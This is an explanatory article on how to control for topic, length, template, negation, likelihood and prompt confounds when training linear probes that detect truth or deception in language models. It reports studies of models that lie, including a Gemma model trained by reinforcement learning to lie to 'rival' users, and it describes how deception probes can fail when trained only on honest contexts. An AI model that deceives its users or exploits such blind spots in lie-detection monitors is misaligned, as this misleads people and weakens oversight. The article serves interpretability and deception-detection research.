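# Controlling for topic, length and sentence template when probing language models for truth

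## How a truth probe can score well without detecting truth

A truth probe is a small classifier that predicts whether a statement is true, using the numbers a language model computes internally while processing it. Much of the interest in these probes comes from lie detection. Language models sometimes output claims that they would label false in another context, so the output alone may not reveal what the model has computed about the claim. A probe offers a second source of evidence. Published scores are often high. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) reported 94% accuracy both on simple factual statements and on lies that models told in more realistic scenarios.

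If the true statements in a dataset also differ from the false ones in subject matter or length, a probe can score well by detecting that difference instead of truth. Researchers guard against this by comparing true and false examples only within groups that match on such features.

### Activations and linear probes

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, a list of numbers. The model's layers then update these vectors one after another. An activation is the vector for one token at one layer. Bürger and colleagues fed LLaMA3-8B, an open model from Meta, one statement at a time and kept the final token's activation at layer 12, a vector of 4,096 numbers. They chose layer 12 because the activations for true and false statements were furthest apart there. They chose the final token because Marks and Tegmark (2023), in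 *The Geometry of Truth*, had swapped activations between runs of a model and found that those at the end of a statement influenced whether the model labeled it true or false.

The linear probe itself comes from work on image networks. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared their probes to thermometers that one can place at many points in a network at once. A probe has its own weights, and training it leaves the model unchanged. With two classes, true and false, the probe is

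p(true) = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here x is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. To train the probe, a researcher collects statements with known labels, records x for each, and uses logistic regression to adjust w and b until the predicted probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. Marks and Tegmark trained each probe on a random 80% of a dataset and used the remaining 20% when testing on that same dataset. They also tried a simpler method, in which w is the average activation of the true statements minus the average activation of the false ones.

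The labels are the only information about truth that either recipe uses, so w ends up pointing towards whatever in x correlates with them. That may not be truth, because x also encodes many other properties of a statement. When Marks and Tegmark plotted LLaMA-2-7B's activations for statements comparing two numbers, the points clustered by surface features such as the presence of the token "eighty". When they took activations over a statement's last word instead of its closing punctuation, they sometimes saw a cluster of statements ending in "China", whether true or false.

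### Accuracy and AUROC

Accuracy is the share of statements that the probe puts on the correct side of a threshold, usually p = 0.5. Whether an accuracy is good depends on the mix of true and false statements. If 80% of the statements are true, a probe that always answers "true" has an accuracy of 80%.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true example scores above a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half:

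AUROC = P(s_true > s_false) + ½ P(s_true = s_false).

An AUROC of 1 means that the probe ranks every true example above every false one, 0.5 is chance, and a value below 0.5 means that it tends to rank false examples above true ones. Bürger and colleagues found a direction in activation space that separates true and false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

### Confounds and groups

A confound is a feature other than truth that is associated with the true/false label in a dataset and that a probe could use instead of truth. A surface cue is a confound that can be read from the text alone. A group is a set of examples that share a feature the researcher wants to hold fixed, such as a topic or question.

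Several confounds are common. Topic is the most obvious. If most of the statements about cities are true and most of those about companies are false, a probe can score well by detecting the topic. Length becomes a confound when people qualify true answers carefully and state false ones bluntly, which makes the true answers longer. A template, meaning a fixed sentence form with slots to fill, is a confound if, for example, most of the sentences built around "is not" are false. Question difficulty matters for probes that predict whether a model's own answer is correct, because models answer most easy questions correctly and most hard ones incorrectly. The prompt can also reveal the label, as when every true answer follows an instruction to be honest and every false one follows an instruction to lie.

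Problem difficulty alone can produce a high AUROC. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, took 192,315 attempts at maths problems by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and scored each attempt by how often the model's other attempts at the same problem had succeeded. This score, which uses nothing from the attempt itself, had an AUROC of 0.873, within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 reported for published probes of reasoning models.

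A dataset can acquire a confound unintentionally. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) describes test sets that combine easy questions about the past with questions about events after the model's training data ends. The labels "correct" and "older" then nearly coincide, so a probe for correctness can score well by detecting that a question mentions 2025.

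So a probe's score can come from differences between groups or from differences inside a group. The formula for the probe makes the distinction exact. Let m be the average activation of the group a statement belongs to. Then

w · x = w · m + w · (x − m).

The first term is the same for every statement in a group, so it can raise or lower the scores of a whole topic, but only the second term can rank one city statement above another. Pooled AUROC compares all true-false pairs, whatever groups they come from, so either term can raise it. Within-group AUROC compares only pairs from the same group and then averages over groups, so the first term has no effect.

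### A worked example with two topics

A dataset might have 80 true and 20 false statements on topic A, and 20 true and 80 false statements on topic B. A classifier that uses only the topic could call every statement in A true and every statement in B false. It would be right about the 80 true statements in A and the 80 false ones in B, so its accuracy would be 160 out of 200, or 80%.

For the AUROC, pair each of the 100 true statements with each of the 100 false ones. There are 10,000 pairs, of four kinds.

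| True statement from | False statement from | Number of pairs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 80 × 80 = 6,400 | true one scores higher |
| B | A | 20 × 20 = 400 | false one scores higher |
| A | A | 80 × 20 = 1,600 | tie |
| B | B | 20 × 80 = 1,600 | tie |

The 6,400 wins count in full and the 3,200 ties count half, so the pooled AUROC is (6,400 + 1,600) / 10,000 = 0.80. Within each topic, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5. Bulut notes more generally that any score that depends only on the group has an AUROC of 0.5 within groups, however well it does on the pooled data.

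Accuracy is a less reliable guide here. The classifier still scores 80% inside topic A, because it calls every statement in A true and 80% of them are. A constant answer would score the same, but someone who checked accuracy topic by topic would see 80% twice and might conclude that the classifier had passed.

Topic differences can also make a probe's score too low. A probe might rank every true statement above every false one within each topic but, perhaps because it was fitted to other data, score everything in B above everything in A. It would correctly rank all 3,200 same-topic pairs and the 400 pairs that compare a true B statement with a false A statement, but it would get the other 6,400 wrong. Its pooled AUROC would be 0.36, which is worse than chance.

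Both of these cases leave some true and false statements on the same topic to compare. If A held only true statements and B only false ones, there would be none, and no analysis of the dataset could separate topic from truth. This is called aliasing. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) identifies perfect aliasing in truth probes trained only on compliant contexts, and recommends adding deceptive contexts to the training data where labelled examples exist.

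Medical imaging offers a real example of the problem with the two topics. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained an image classifier on chest X-rays from two hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and in 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861. The trained classifier reached 0.931 on the pooled test data, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. So it did detect something about pneumonia, but less than the pooled figure suggested. A second network identified the source hospital for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from each system, so the images contained enough information to tell the hospitals apart.

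Zech and colleagues then varied the confound by drawing training sets with the same overall rate of pneumonia but different rates at the two hospitals. Compared with training on a balanced set, training on a set with a tenfold difference between the hospitals raised the score on new pooled data from those hospitals, but not on X-rays from a third hospital system in Indiana. This is stronger evidence than the gap between pooled and within-hospital scores, because the experiment was designed to change only how well the hospital predicted the label.

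### Why more data and random splits do not reveal the problem

Machine learning researchers usually test a classifier on data held back at random. This catches a classifier that has memorised its training examples, but not one that relies on a confound, because a random split gives the test set the same confound. If a researcher trains on 160 of the 200 statements above and tests on the other 40, about 80% of the topic A statements in the test set will again be true, and the rule "A means true" will work about as well as it did in training.

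Collecting more statements from the same source only makes the misleading accuracy estimate more precise. With 40 test statements, the standard error on an accuracy of 80% is about six percentage points. With 4,000, it is about 0.6 points, but the estimate still centres on 80%.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but fell to random guessing once location no longer predicted shape. A rule based on shape and a rule based on location give identical answers on every picture from the original source, so testing on more of these pictures cannot reveal which rule the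 network learned. Geirhos and colleagues add that very large datasets usually contain many opportunities for such shortcuts.

Other routine checks miss the same problem. One is to resample the test set many times and see whether the AUROC is stable, which it will be if every resample contains the confound. Another is to shuffle the test labels and confirm that the AUROC drops to 0.5. A classifier that reads only the topic would pass this check, because shuffling also breaks the link between topic and label. *PARALLAX* (2026), an audit of methods for detecting false model output, runs both checks and adds a comparison with a baseline that uses only the surface text. Of the three, only this comparison could expose a surface cue.

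### What a within-group comparison can establish

If a probe scores 0.75 within topics, differences between topics cannot explain that score, because every group contains only one topic. Other features that vary within the groups still could. For example, comparing attempts at the same maths problem rules out difficulty as an explanation. But Bulut found that in two of the 22 problems he examined this way, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, so a probe could separate them by length.

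A score of 0.5 within groups means that this particular probe relied on differences between groups. The activations may still contain information about truth. A probe fitted to pooled data may have relied on topic because topic was easier to use, and one trained to ignore topic might do better on the same activations.

Other properties go along with truth almost everywhere. "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is in Italy" have the same topic, template and length, but they differ in how many people believe them and in how likely a language model is to write them. Marks and Tegmark fixed topic and template within each of their curated datasets, but they say that their simple, uncontroversial statements cannot distinguish truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable". *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) raises a similar concern that truth probes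 that generalise well to new datasets may track coherence or likelihood rather than truth, and may measure something else again when researchers apply them to plausible falsehoods that people of an earlier era believed.

Even a very high within-group score does not show that a probe detects the model's beliefs, because the probe may be tracking common belief instead. To separate truth from common belief, a dataset needs statements on which the two differ, such as popular misconceptions, and matching on topic or length does not supply them.

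## Building true and false statements that share a topic and template

Researchers who write their own dataset can remove many confounds before training a probe. They usually fix a sentence template and complete it once correctly and once incorrectly, so the true and false statements share a topic and most of their words. This method developed from research on sentence embeddings, where probes predicted grammatical properties rather than truth.

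### Controls for length and word content

A sentence embedding is a single vector that a neural network uses to represent a sentence. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single vector*, tested what these vectors encode with ten classification tasks, and tried to prevent classifiers from relying on sentence length or individual words. One task was to predict the depth of a sentence's grammatical tree, which measures how deeply its phrases are nested. Longer sentences usually have deeper trees, so Conneau and colleagues sampled sentences to remove this correlation. A classifier given only the length then scored 18.1% across eight depth classes, compared with 17.9% for always guessing the most common class.

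Word content was harder to control. In a task about the tense of a sentence's main verb, no target verb form appeared in both the training and test data. A classifier that used only word frequencies still scored 77.7%, where chance was 50%, because other verbs in a sentence tend to share the main verb's tense.

Another task was to detect whether someone had replaced a word in a sentence. A random replacement often looks odd beside its neighbours, so Conneau and colleagues chose replacements that formed word pairs about as common as the original pairs. A classifier based on word pairs then scored 39.9%, which is below chance. Datasets of true and false statements have a similar problem, because a randomly chosen wrong answer is often implausible. The early datasets did not include a control like this.

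### Azaria and Mitchell's six topics

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, built a dataset of 6,084 sentences on six topics: cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For the first five, they started from a table with one row per entity and one column per property. The row for hydrogen gave the true statement "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1". To make a false statement, they replaced the value with one from another row chosen at random, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34", and drew again if the two values matched. For scientific facts, they asked ChatGPT for well-known facts and their opposites, then removed 48 sentences that at least one of two human annotators had questioned.

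Their probe was a small neural network with three hidden layers. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, repeating this for each topic. As a text-only baseline, they trained the same kind of classifier on sentence vectors from BERT, an older language model, instead of the probed model's activations. The table gives accuracies for two probed models, each at the layer with the best average.

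| Held-out topic | OPT-6.7b | LLaMA2-7b | BERT baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81% | 92% | 54% |
| Inventions | 73% | 89% | 55% |
| Chemical elements | 62% | 69% | 56% |
| Animals | 61% | 78% | 52% |
| Companies | 81% | 87% | 55% |
| Scientific facts | 68% | 83% | 53% |
| Average | 71% | 83% | 54% |

Asking OPT-6.7b directly, with a few labelled examples in the prompt, also gave about 54%. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) later retrained the probes and the BERT baseline in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* and obtained nearly the same averages.

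Testing on a held-out topic rules out some explanations for a probe's accuracy. If most training statements ending in "China" were true, a probe could learn that pattern, but it would not help the probe classify statements about animals. An accuracy well above 50% on the held-out topic therefore means the probe learned something the topics have in common.

Five of the six topics take their false values from random rows, which produces sentences such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion", an example that Servedio and colleagues criticise. A probe could therefore transfer from elements to animals by detecting odd pairings rather than truth. Bürger and colleagues point out that Azaria and Mitchell's classifier was trained only on affirmative statements and fails on negated ones.

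Holding out a topic does not remove cues that predict the label within the five training topics, and the probe can still give them weight. If such a cue is missing from the sixth topic, or predicts the opposite label there, the probe will score lower than the activations would allow. This makes the 61% accuracy on animals hard to interpret. Azaria and Mitchell suggest that OPT-6.7b saw little text about animals, but the probe may also have learned cues from the other topics that did not help. The BERT baseline was also trained on other topics, so its 54% does not measure how well the text predicts the label within one topic.

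### Filling one template correctly and incorrectly

To equalise cues within a topic, the researcher has to control which values fill the template. Marks and Tegmark's cities dataset is a good example because they describe each choice. Its template, "The city of [city] is in [country]", fixes the topic, the word order and, apart from differences between names, the length.

To choose the cities, Marks and Tegmark took a list of world cities and kept those with more than 500,000 people, in widely recognised countries. They removed city-states and any city that shared its name with another on the list, since a shared name could make a supposedly false statement true. They chose large cities because they wanted statements that the models were very likely to understand, so that a model's ignorance would not be mistaken for a missing representation of truth. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in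 *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, describe this risk using the statement "The city of Bissau is in Congo". The statement is false, but a model that never encountered Bissau in training may have no basis for judging it.

Each city appears in two statements, one with its own country and one with a wrong country. This gives equal numbers of true and false statements, and the city's name alone cannot predict the label. The dataset has 1,496 statements, or 748 pairs.

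The country's name can still predict the label, depending on how the researcher chooses the wrong country. Suppose a list has 200 cities, with 40 in China, 40 in India and 8 in each of 15 other countries. The researcher could make every wrong country equally likely. Marks and Tegmark instead drew the wrong country with a probability equal to its frequency among the true statements. The table shows the expected counts under each rule.

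| Country named | True statements | False, all wrong countries equally likely | False, drawn by frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 40 | 10 | 35 |
| India | 40 | 10 | 35 |
| 15 others combined | 120 | 180 | 130 |
| Total | 200 | 200 | 200 |

When countries are drawn with equal chances, 80% of the statements that name China are true. A classifier that ignored the city and called a statement true only if it named China or India would get 260 of the 400 statements right, or 65%. When countries are drawn by frequency, the same rule gets 210 right, or 52.5%.

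The small remaining advantage comes from the Chinese and Indian cities, which can never be paired with their own country in a false statement. To remove it, a researcher can shuffle the 200 countries among the 200 cities until no city has its own country. Every country then appears equally often in true and false statements. Azaria and Mitchell draw wrong answers from random rows, which has nearly the same effect as Marks and Tegmark's rule because a value that fills many rows is more likely to be drawn.

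If one value is correct for more than half of the entities, no rule for choosing false values can make it appear equally often in true and false statements. Azaria and Mitchell's dataset includes statements about whether an element is normally a solid, a liquid or a gas. If nine in ten elements are solids, at most one in ten false statements can end in "solid", because that ending is false only for the other elements. A classifier that labels every statement ending in "solid" true and the rest false would then be right at least 90% of the time. Servedio and colleagues make a related objection to this template, arguing that having so few possible values makes the facts easier to evaluate.

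### Translations and number comparisons

Marks and Tegmark's translation dataset has 354 statements that use the template "The Spanish word '[Spanish word]' means '[English word]'". They paired half of the Spanish words with their correct translations and the other half with random English words from elsewhere in the dataset. Marks, who speaks Spanish, then removed ambiguous words by hand.

Each Spanish word, unlike each city, appears only once, so the true and false statements are not matched pairs. Choosing English words at random may also leave a grammatical cue. A true statement pairs the verb "imaginar" with the verb "to imagine", whereas a random draw can pair a verb with a noun. A probe could do better than chance by checking whether the two words are the same part of speech.

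The comparison datasets use "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", with the numbers written as words. Marks and Tegmark used fifty-one to ninety-nine and left out multiples of ten, which leaves 45 numbers. Pairing each with the other 44 gives 45 × 44 = 1,980 statements per template. Every pair of numbers appears in both orders, so each true statement has a false partner with the same words.

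In the "larger than" dataset, the last number alone helps predict whether a statement is true. Statements ending in "larger than fifty-one" are always true, and those ending in "larger than ninety-nine" are always false. Calling a statement true whenever its last number is below 75 would be right about 76% of the time. In the "smaller than" dataset, the pattern is reversed. If a researcher combines the two datasets, each number comes last in equally many true and false statements, and neither the last number nor the word "larger" predicts the label on its own.

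### Why combine several narrow datasets

Marks and Tegmark varied the topic and template between datasets to find out whether models represent truth in the same way across very different statements. They could not test this with a single narrow dataset. A large mixed collection might work, but some topics could have a higher share of true statements than others. If each narrow dataset is half true and half false, the combined data can cover many topics without the topic predicting the label.

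A narrow dataset also makes the activations easier to examine, because little varies except truth. When Marks and Tegmark plotted activations for the curated datasets along the two directions of greatest variation, true and false statements separated clearly in the 13-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2.

Combining datasets can also cancel cues that are related to truth in opposite directions. Suppose a feature has a higher average value for true statements than for false ones in one dataset, and a lower average value in another. A probe built from the difference between the true and false averages will give the feature positive weight in the first dataset and negative weight in the second. If the differences are equally large and the datasets are the same size, the weights cancel when the researcher trains on both. A feature whose averages differ in the same direction in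 both datasets keeps its weight.

Marks and Tegmark tested this idea with two datasets of number comparisons, one using "larger than" and the other "smaller than". In the 13-billion-parameter model, the two datasets separated along opposite directions, so the most prominent difference between true and false statements reversed with the template. In the 70-billion-parameter model, they separated along a common direction. Adding the "smaller than" statements to the probes' training data improved average accuracy on other datasets. In both models, probes trained on the two comparison datasets scored above 95% on the translations with each of three training methods. The size of a number cannot explain that result, because the translation statements don't compare numbers.

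Marks and Tegmark built 1,500 statements of the form "It is the case both that [statement 1] and that [statement 2]". If each part independently had an even chance of being true, the whole would be true only a quarter of the time. To balance true and false statements, they instead made each part true with probability 1/√2, or about 71%, so the whole is true with probability (1/√2)² = 1/2.

### What a matched template leaves uncontrolled

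Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad argue that a phrase such as "The city of Riga is in" has no truth value until the next word. The two statements in a matched pair about Paris are identical up to the country, so any difference in their activations must come from the country's name, either by itself or in combination with the city. Drawing countries by frequency roughly equalises how often each name appears in true and false statements overall, but one statement in the pair still contains "France" and the other "Italy". This difference matters most at the last token of the country's name, where Marks and Tegmark saw the cluster of "China" statements, but the activation at the full stop can also carry information about the country.

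A fully crossed set pairs every city with every country. Pairing Paris and Rome with France and Italy gives two true statements and two false ones, with each city and each country appearing once in each group. Neither name alone predicts the label, so a probe can predict it only from the relation between city and country.

Changing which country a city is paired with can change more than the statement's truth. Paris and France appear together in text far more often than Paris and Italy do. Marks and Tegmark suggest that a model might represent this "close association", using Beijing and China as their example. In affirmative statements about where cities are, the closely associated pair is usually the true one, so swapping country names between statements cannot separate association from truth.

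Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad include a third class of statements that most datasets lack. Alongside 1,392 true and 1,358 false affirmative statements about cities, they include 876 about invented places, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which they label neither true nor false. In a case study, they found that existing two-class probes often confidently labelled such statements as true or false. A high score on an ordinary true/false dataset therefore does not show that a probe can distinguish false statements from ones the model has no information about.

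Text probability is also uncontrolled. A language model assigns a probability to each token given the ones before it, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole sentence. Across varied sentences, that probability is a poor guide to truth because length and word choice affect it so much. In Azaria and Mitchell's example, OPT-6.7b assigned "Humans don't need water" a probability about 400,000 times higher than "H2O is water, which is essential for humans".

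A template removes most of those differences. The remaining ones depend mainly on how well the last word fits the rest of the sentence, which is closely related to truth. Marks and Tegmark found that the correlation between truth and the log probability LLaMA-2-70B assigned to a sentence was 0.85 for the affirmative city statements and 0.95 for the translations. Matching the template thus controls length and wording but makes probability a better predictor of the label.

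These correlations are high enough to explain an excellent probe score. In a balanced dataset, a correlation of 0.85 places the true and false averages about 3.2 within-group standard deviations apart. If the log probabilities in each group follow a bell curve with the same spread, ranking the statements by probability alone would give an AUROC of about 0.99. A probe that scored 0.99 on the city statements could therefore be detecting either truth or probability. Negated statements can help distinguish the two, because the true version is often less probable than the false one.

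Another approach is to choose false answers that are plausible to the model. Servedio and colleagues did this for the five topics that Azaria and Mitchell had built from tables. They measured plausibility by perplexity, which is lower for text the model predicts well. For each fact, they put every alternative value into the template and calculated the perplexity of the result. They kept the fact only if the true version ranked among the most predictable tenth of the candidates, since a poor rank suggested that the model had not learned it. They then sampled a false version whose perplexity was less than 10% above that of the true one. In the rebuilt datasets, false statements were often more predictable than true ones.

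Servedio and colleagues trained probes on the original data and tested them on the rebuilt data. For LLaMA2-7b at layer 16, average accuracy over the five topics was 74%, compared with 83% on the original statements. Accuracy fell only from 92% to 89% on cities, but from 79% to 58% on animals. The rebuilt animal set has only 116 sentences, which gives a standard error of about five percentage points, so a drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Removing facts that the model seemed not to know should, if anything, have made the test easier. The probe's original score on animals therefore probably depended heavily on implausible false statements, while its score on cities did not.

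However, choosing plausible answers can undo the frequency matching. Servedio and colleagues found that models assigned higher probability to certain values whatever the subject of the sentence. If a model assigns high probability to one country after almost any city, that country will appear in a disproportionate share of the false statements, and its name will again help to predict the label. A researcher who selects false answers by perplexity therefore needs to recount the endings afterwards.

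## Separating truth from negation, likelihood and instructions

Matched pairs can't separate truth from probability, because the true statement in each pair is usually also the more probable one. Researchers can separate truth from a confound like probability by crossing the two. They include true and false examples at every level of the confound, ideally in equal numbers, so that the level does not predict the label.

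### Crossing truth with polarity

Polarity, meaning whether a statement is affirmative or negated, has two levels, so crossing it with truth gives four kinds of statement.

| | Closely associated names | Unassociated names |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | "Paris is in France" (true) | "Paris is in Italy" (false) |
| Negated | "Paris is not in France" (false) | "Paris is not in Italy" (true) |

In the top row, the names in the true statement go together, so a probe trained only on affirmative statements could learn either truth or whether the names go together, and get the same score. In the bottom row, the names in the false statement go together. A probe that had learned "these words go together" would have an AUROC of 1 on the affirmative statements and 0 on the negated ones.

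Let a be 1 if the names are associated and −1 if they are not, let n be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one, and let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. Then t = a × n. If every statement is affirmative, n is always 1 and t = a, so truth and association cannot be told apart. If association and negation are crossed, with equal numbers of statements in all four combinations of a and n, neither a nor n is correlated with t.

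A linear score that used only association (a) and polarity (n) would have the form s = αa + βn + c. The scores of the two true statements add up to 2c, and so do those of the two false ones. The score therefore can't rank both true statements above both false ones, and its AUROC is exactly 0.5 whatever α and β are. Its accuracy could still reach 75% if it classified only "Paris is in France" as true. A linear probe with an AUROC well above 0.5 on the crossed set must be using something in the activations that reflects how association and polarity combine.

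The design predates truth probes. *What BERT is not* (2019) took sentences from a 1983 study of human expectations, in which "A robin is a" and "A robin is not a" could each end in "bird" or "tree". Many words truthfully complete the negated sentence, so negation also makes the ending harder to predict.

### Levinstein and Herrmann's negation test

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested whether probes like Azaria and Mitchell's work on negated statements. They trained the same kind of small neural network on activations from the last layer, layer 56 and layer 52 of LLaMA 30b, and kept the best of ten probes for each dataset and layer. They negated some of the statements about scientific facts and companies, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true.

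The table gives accuracies. For the middle two columns, the training data came from the other affirmative topics. For the last column, Levinstein and Herrmann added the affirmative statements on the tested topic and the negated statements on the other topic.

| Topic and layer | Affirmative | Negated | Negated, after adding negated training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, last layer | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
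| Facts, layer 56 | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| Facts, layer 52 | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |
| Companies, last layer | 72.2% | 55.5% | 56.7% |
| Companies, layer 56 | 76.6% | 46.0% | 62.9% |
| Companies, layer 52 | 74.2% | 43.1% | 59.6% |

Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the original probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth only in the training data. The below-chance accuracies support this, but they do not show that the probes ignored "not". A probe that ignored it would get a negated statement wrong whenever it got the affirmative version right, which would put its accuracy on negated facts near 18%, but the observed accuracies are about 40%. The probes may have partly registered negation, or the word "not" may have moved most scores to the same side of the threshold, which pulls accuracy towards 50% without changing the ranking. AUROC would have helped to distinguish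 these explanations.

The last column is weaker evidence than it looks. When the test was on facts, the added data contained 550 negated statements about companies, while the original datasets contained about 16,000 statements, nearly all affirmative. Negated statements made up about 3% of the training data, so training would have penalised a probe that relied on association on very few examples. Crossing works only if each cell has enough examples that relying on the confound doesn't help the probe.

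### Adding negated statements in equal numbers

Marks and Tegmark negated every statement in their city and translation datasets, which gave them as many negated statements as affirmative ones. Negation reversed the correlation between truth and LLaMA-2-70B's log probabilities, from 0.85 to −0.63 for cities and from 0.95 to −0.89 for translations. This happened because "France" remains the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in", although it makes the statement false.

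Ranking by probability alone would usually put false statements above true ones in both negated datasets. Under the same bell-curve assumption that gave an AUROC of about 0.99 for affirmative cities, the AUROC would be about 0.13 for negated cities and less than 0.01 for negated translations. A probe that scores well on affirmative and negated statements separately therefore can't be ranking them by probability.

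Marks and Tegmark trained some probes on affirmative statements about cities and others on both affirmative and negated ones, then tested both kinds on their other datasets. Adding the negated statements raised average accuracy, mostly because the probes did better on negated statements about Spanish translations. So what the probes learned about "not" carried over from geography to Spanish vocabulary. The benefit was small for datasets without negation.

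They also trained probes to detect probability, using 10,000 passages of nonfactual text that ended in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. These probes were accurate on affirmative translations but worse than chance on datasets where truth and probability were negatively correlated. This is good evidence that the activations contain information about truth beyond the plausibility of the text.

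Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the probe directions affected the model's output. They added a direction to the activations for false translation statements and measured how far the model moved towards labelling them "TRUE". A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model labelled the false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference between the average activations for true and false statements scored 0.77 when calculated from affirmative statements about cities alone and 0.85 when negated ones were included. Including the negated statements raised the score for logistic regression from 0.13 to 0.33. However, the average-difference direction from the nonfactual text scored 0.70. The test used only affirmative translations, for which truth and probability are almost interchangeable, so it can't show which of them a direction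 represents.

The layer probed also matters. In early layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, true city statements separated from false ones in opposite directions for affirmative and negated statements. The two directions then became perpendicular and aligned in later layers. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the model first represents something like close association, then a more abstract property that applies to both affirmative and negated statements. Bürger and colleagues describe a related pattern, with one general truth direction and another that depends on whether the statement is negated. However, Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed to transfer even in very late layers of a different model.

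### When the prompt predicts the label

Truth is harder to cross with instructions than with negation. To collect lies, researchers often give a chat model one system prompt, the instruction that precedes a conversation, for honest answers and another for dishonest ones. If every true answer follows the honest prompt and every false answer follows the dishonest one, truth and prompt are aliased. Within-group AUROC is then undefined, and no later adjustment can separate them. Subtracting each prompt's average activation, for example, would also subtract the average difference between true and false answers.

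Some deception probes deliberately use the prompt as the label. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, studied probes trained on factual statements that were each paired with both an honest prompt and a deceptive one. They left out the last five tokens of each response so that the activations would come from before the statement was complete. This keeps the probe from using the statement's truth and leaves the prompt as the only systematic difference between the two classes.

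Natarajan and colleagues trained about 2,000 such probes, varying the prompt pair, factual statements, layer and method of selecting tokens. Changing the wording of the instructions in the prompt pair affected performance far more than changing the facts. The prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC for Gemma 2 9B and 71.0% for Llama 3.3 70B, while the factual statements explained 2.5% and 4.5%. These percentages depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor, and they tried only three layers on Gemma.

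With the default prompts, the AUROC ranged from 0.374 to 0.984 across ten deception datasets. The lowest score was on MASK, a benchmark that gives models an incentive to lie. Prompts about lying under pressure raised it to 0.697, although Natarajan and colleagues chose the best prompt after seeing the results on that dataset. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations contained information that separated the classes.

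Natarajan and colleagues interpret these probes as detectors of an intention to deceive, but one of their examples suggests that a probe may instead detect a departure from instructions. A system prompt told the model to protect Boeing's reputation, and the default probe flagged a truthful answer about the 737 MAX as deceptive. The researchers suggest that the probe may respond to truth-telling where a role calls for a lie.

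### The ally and the rival

*The Truth Was Never Gone*, by Dylan Jayabahu, reduces this problem to a game with two possible answers. A system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival, and the model must report the bit correctly to an ally and incorrectly to a rival. Each trial assigns new letters to 0 and 1 so that the probe can't rely on a particular output letter. In one trial, the secret bit is 1, and K stands for 1 and L for 0, so the model should answer K to an ally and L to a rival.

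Jayabahu trained one set of probes only on conversations with allies, where the true bit is always the same as the answer that the task prescribes. A probe trained to predict the true bit therefore receives the same activations and labels as one trained to predict the prescribed answer, so the training data can't determine which of the two a probe detects.

The difference appears with rivals, where the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the true bit. This reverses the labels, so a probe's AUROC for truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer add up to 1. A truth AUROC near 0 therefore means an AUROC near 1 for the prescribed answer.

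Jayabahu tested this on a version of Gemma-2-9B trained with reinforcement learning to lie to every rival. At the final layer, probes trained on conversations with allies had an average AUROC for truth of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, across three training runs of the model. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation, with the true bit as the label, scored 1.000 on the same activations. The model therefore still represented the true bit, though a researcher who saw only the 0.006 might have concluded that it had stopped doing so.

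The mixed probes had 700 training examples, compared with about 350 for the others, and Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers. But a shortage of data would not explain a score of 0.006, because a poorly trained probe should score near 0.5, and this one ranked almost every pair in reverse.

Aliasing does not always produce a reversal. Two other models gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and their ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 with rivals. The labels fit both truth and the prescribed answer, so the result depends on the model and on details of the fit. In Llama-3.1-8B, which had instructions to lie but no such training, two probes had perfect accuracy on new ally conversations under one system prompt, but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival conversations. The only difference was that Jayabahu had trained one probe under that system prompt and the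 other under a reference prompt. Testing on more ally conversations could not have shown which probe would work with rivals.

Because the system prompt states the bit, the mixed probe may have been detecting a stored copy of the prompt. In a second task, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. The mixed probe could detect a stated bit by layer 4, but in this task it stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000. The delay is evidence against simple copying. But Jayabahu could not use reinforcement learning to train a model to lie reliably about a bit it had to infer, so the most striking result has been shown only when the prompt states the answer. The remedy also requires labelled examples of deception, which someone monitoring a model that has never been caught lying may not have.

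### Putting both answers under one persona prompt

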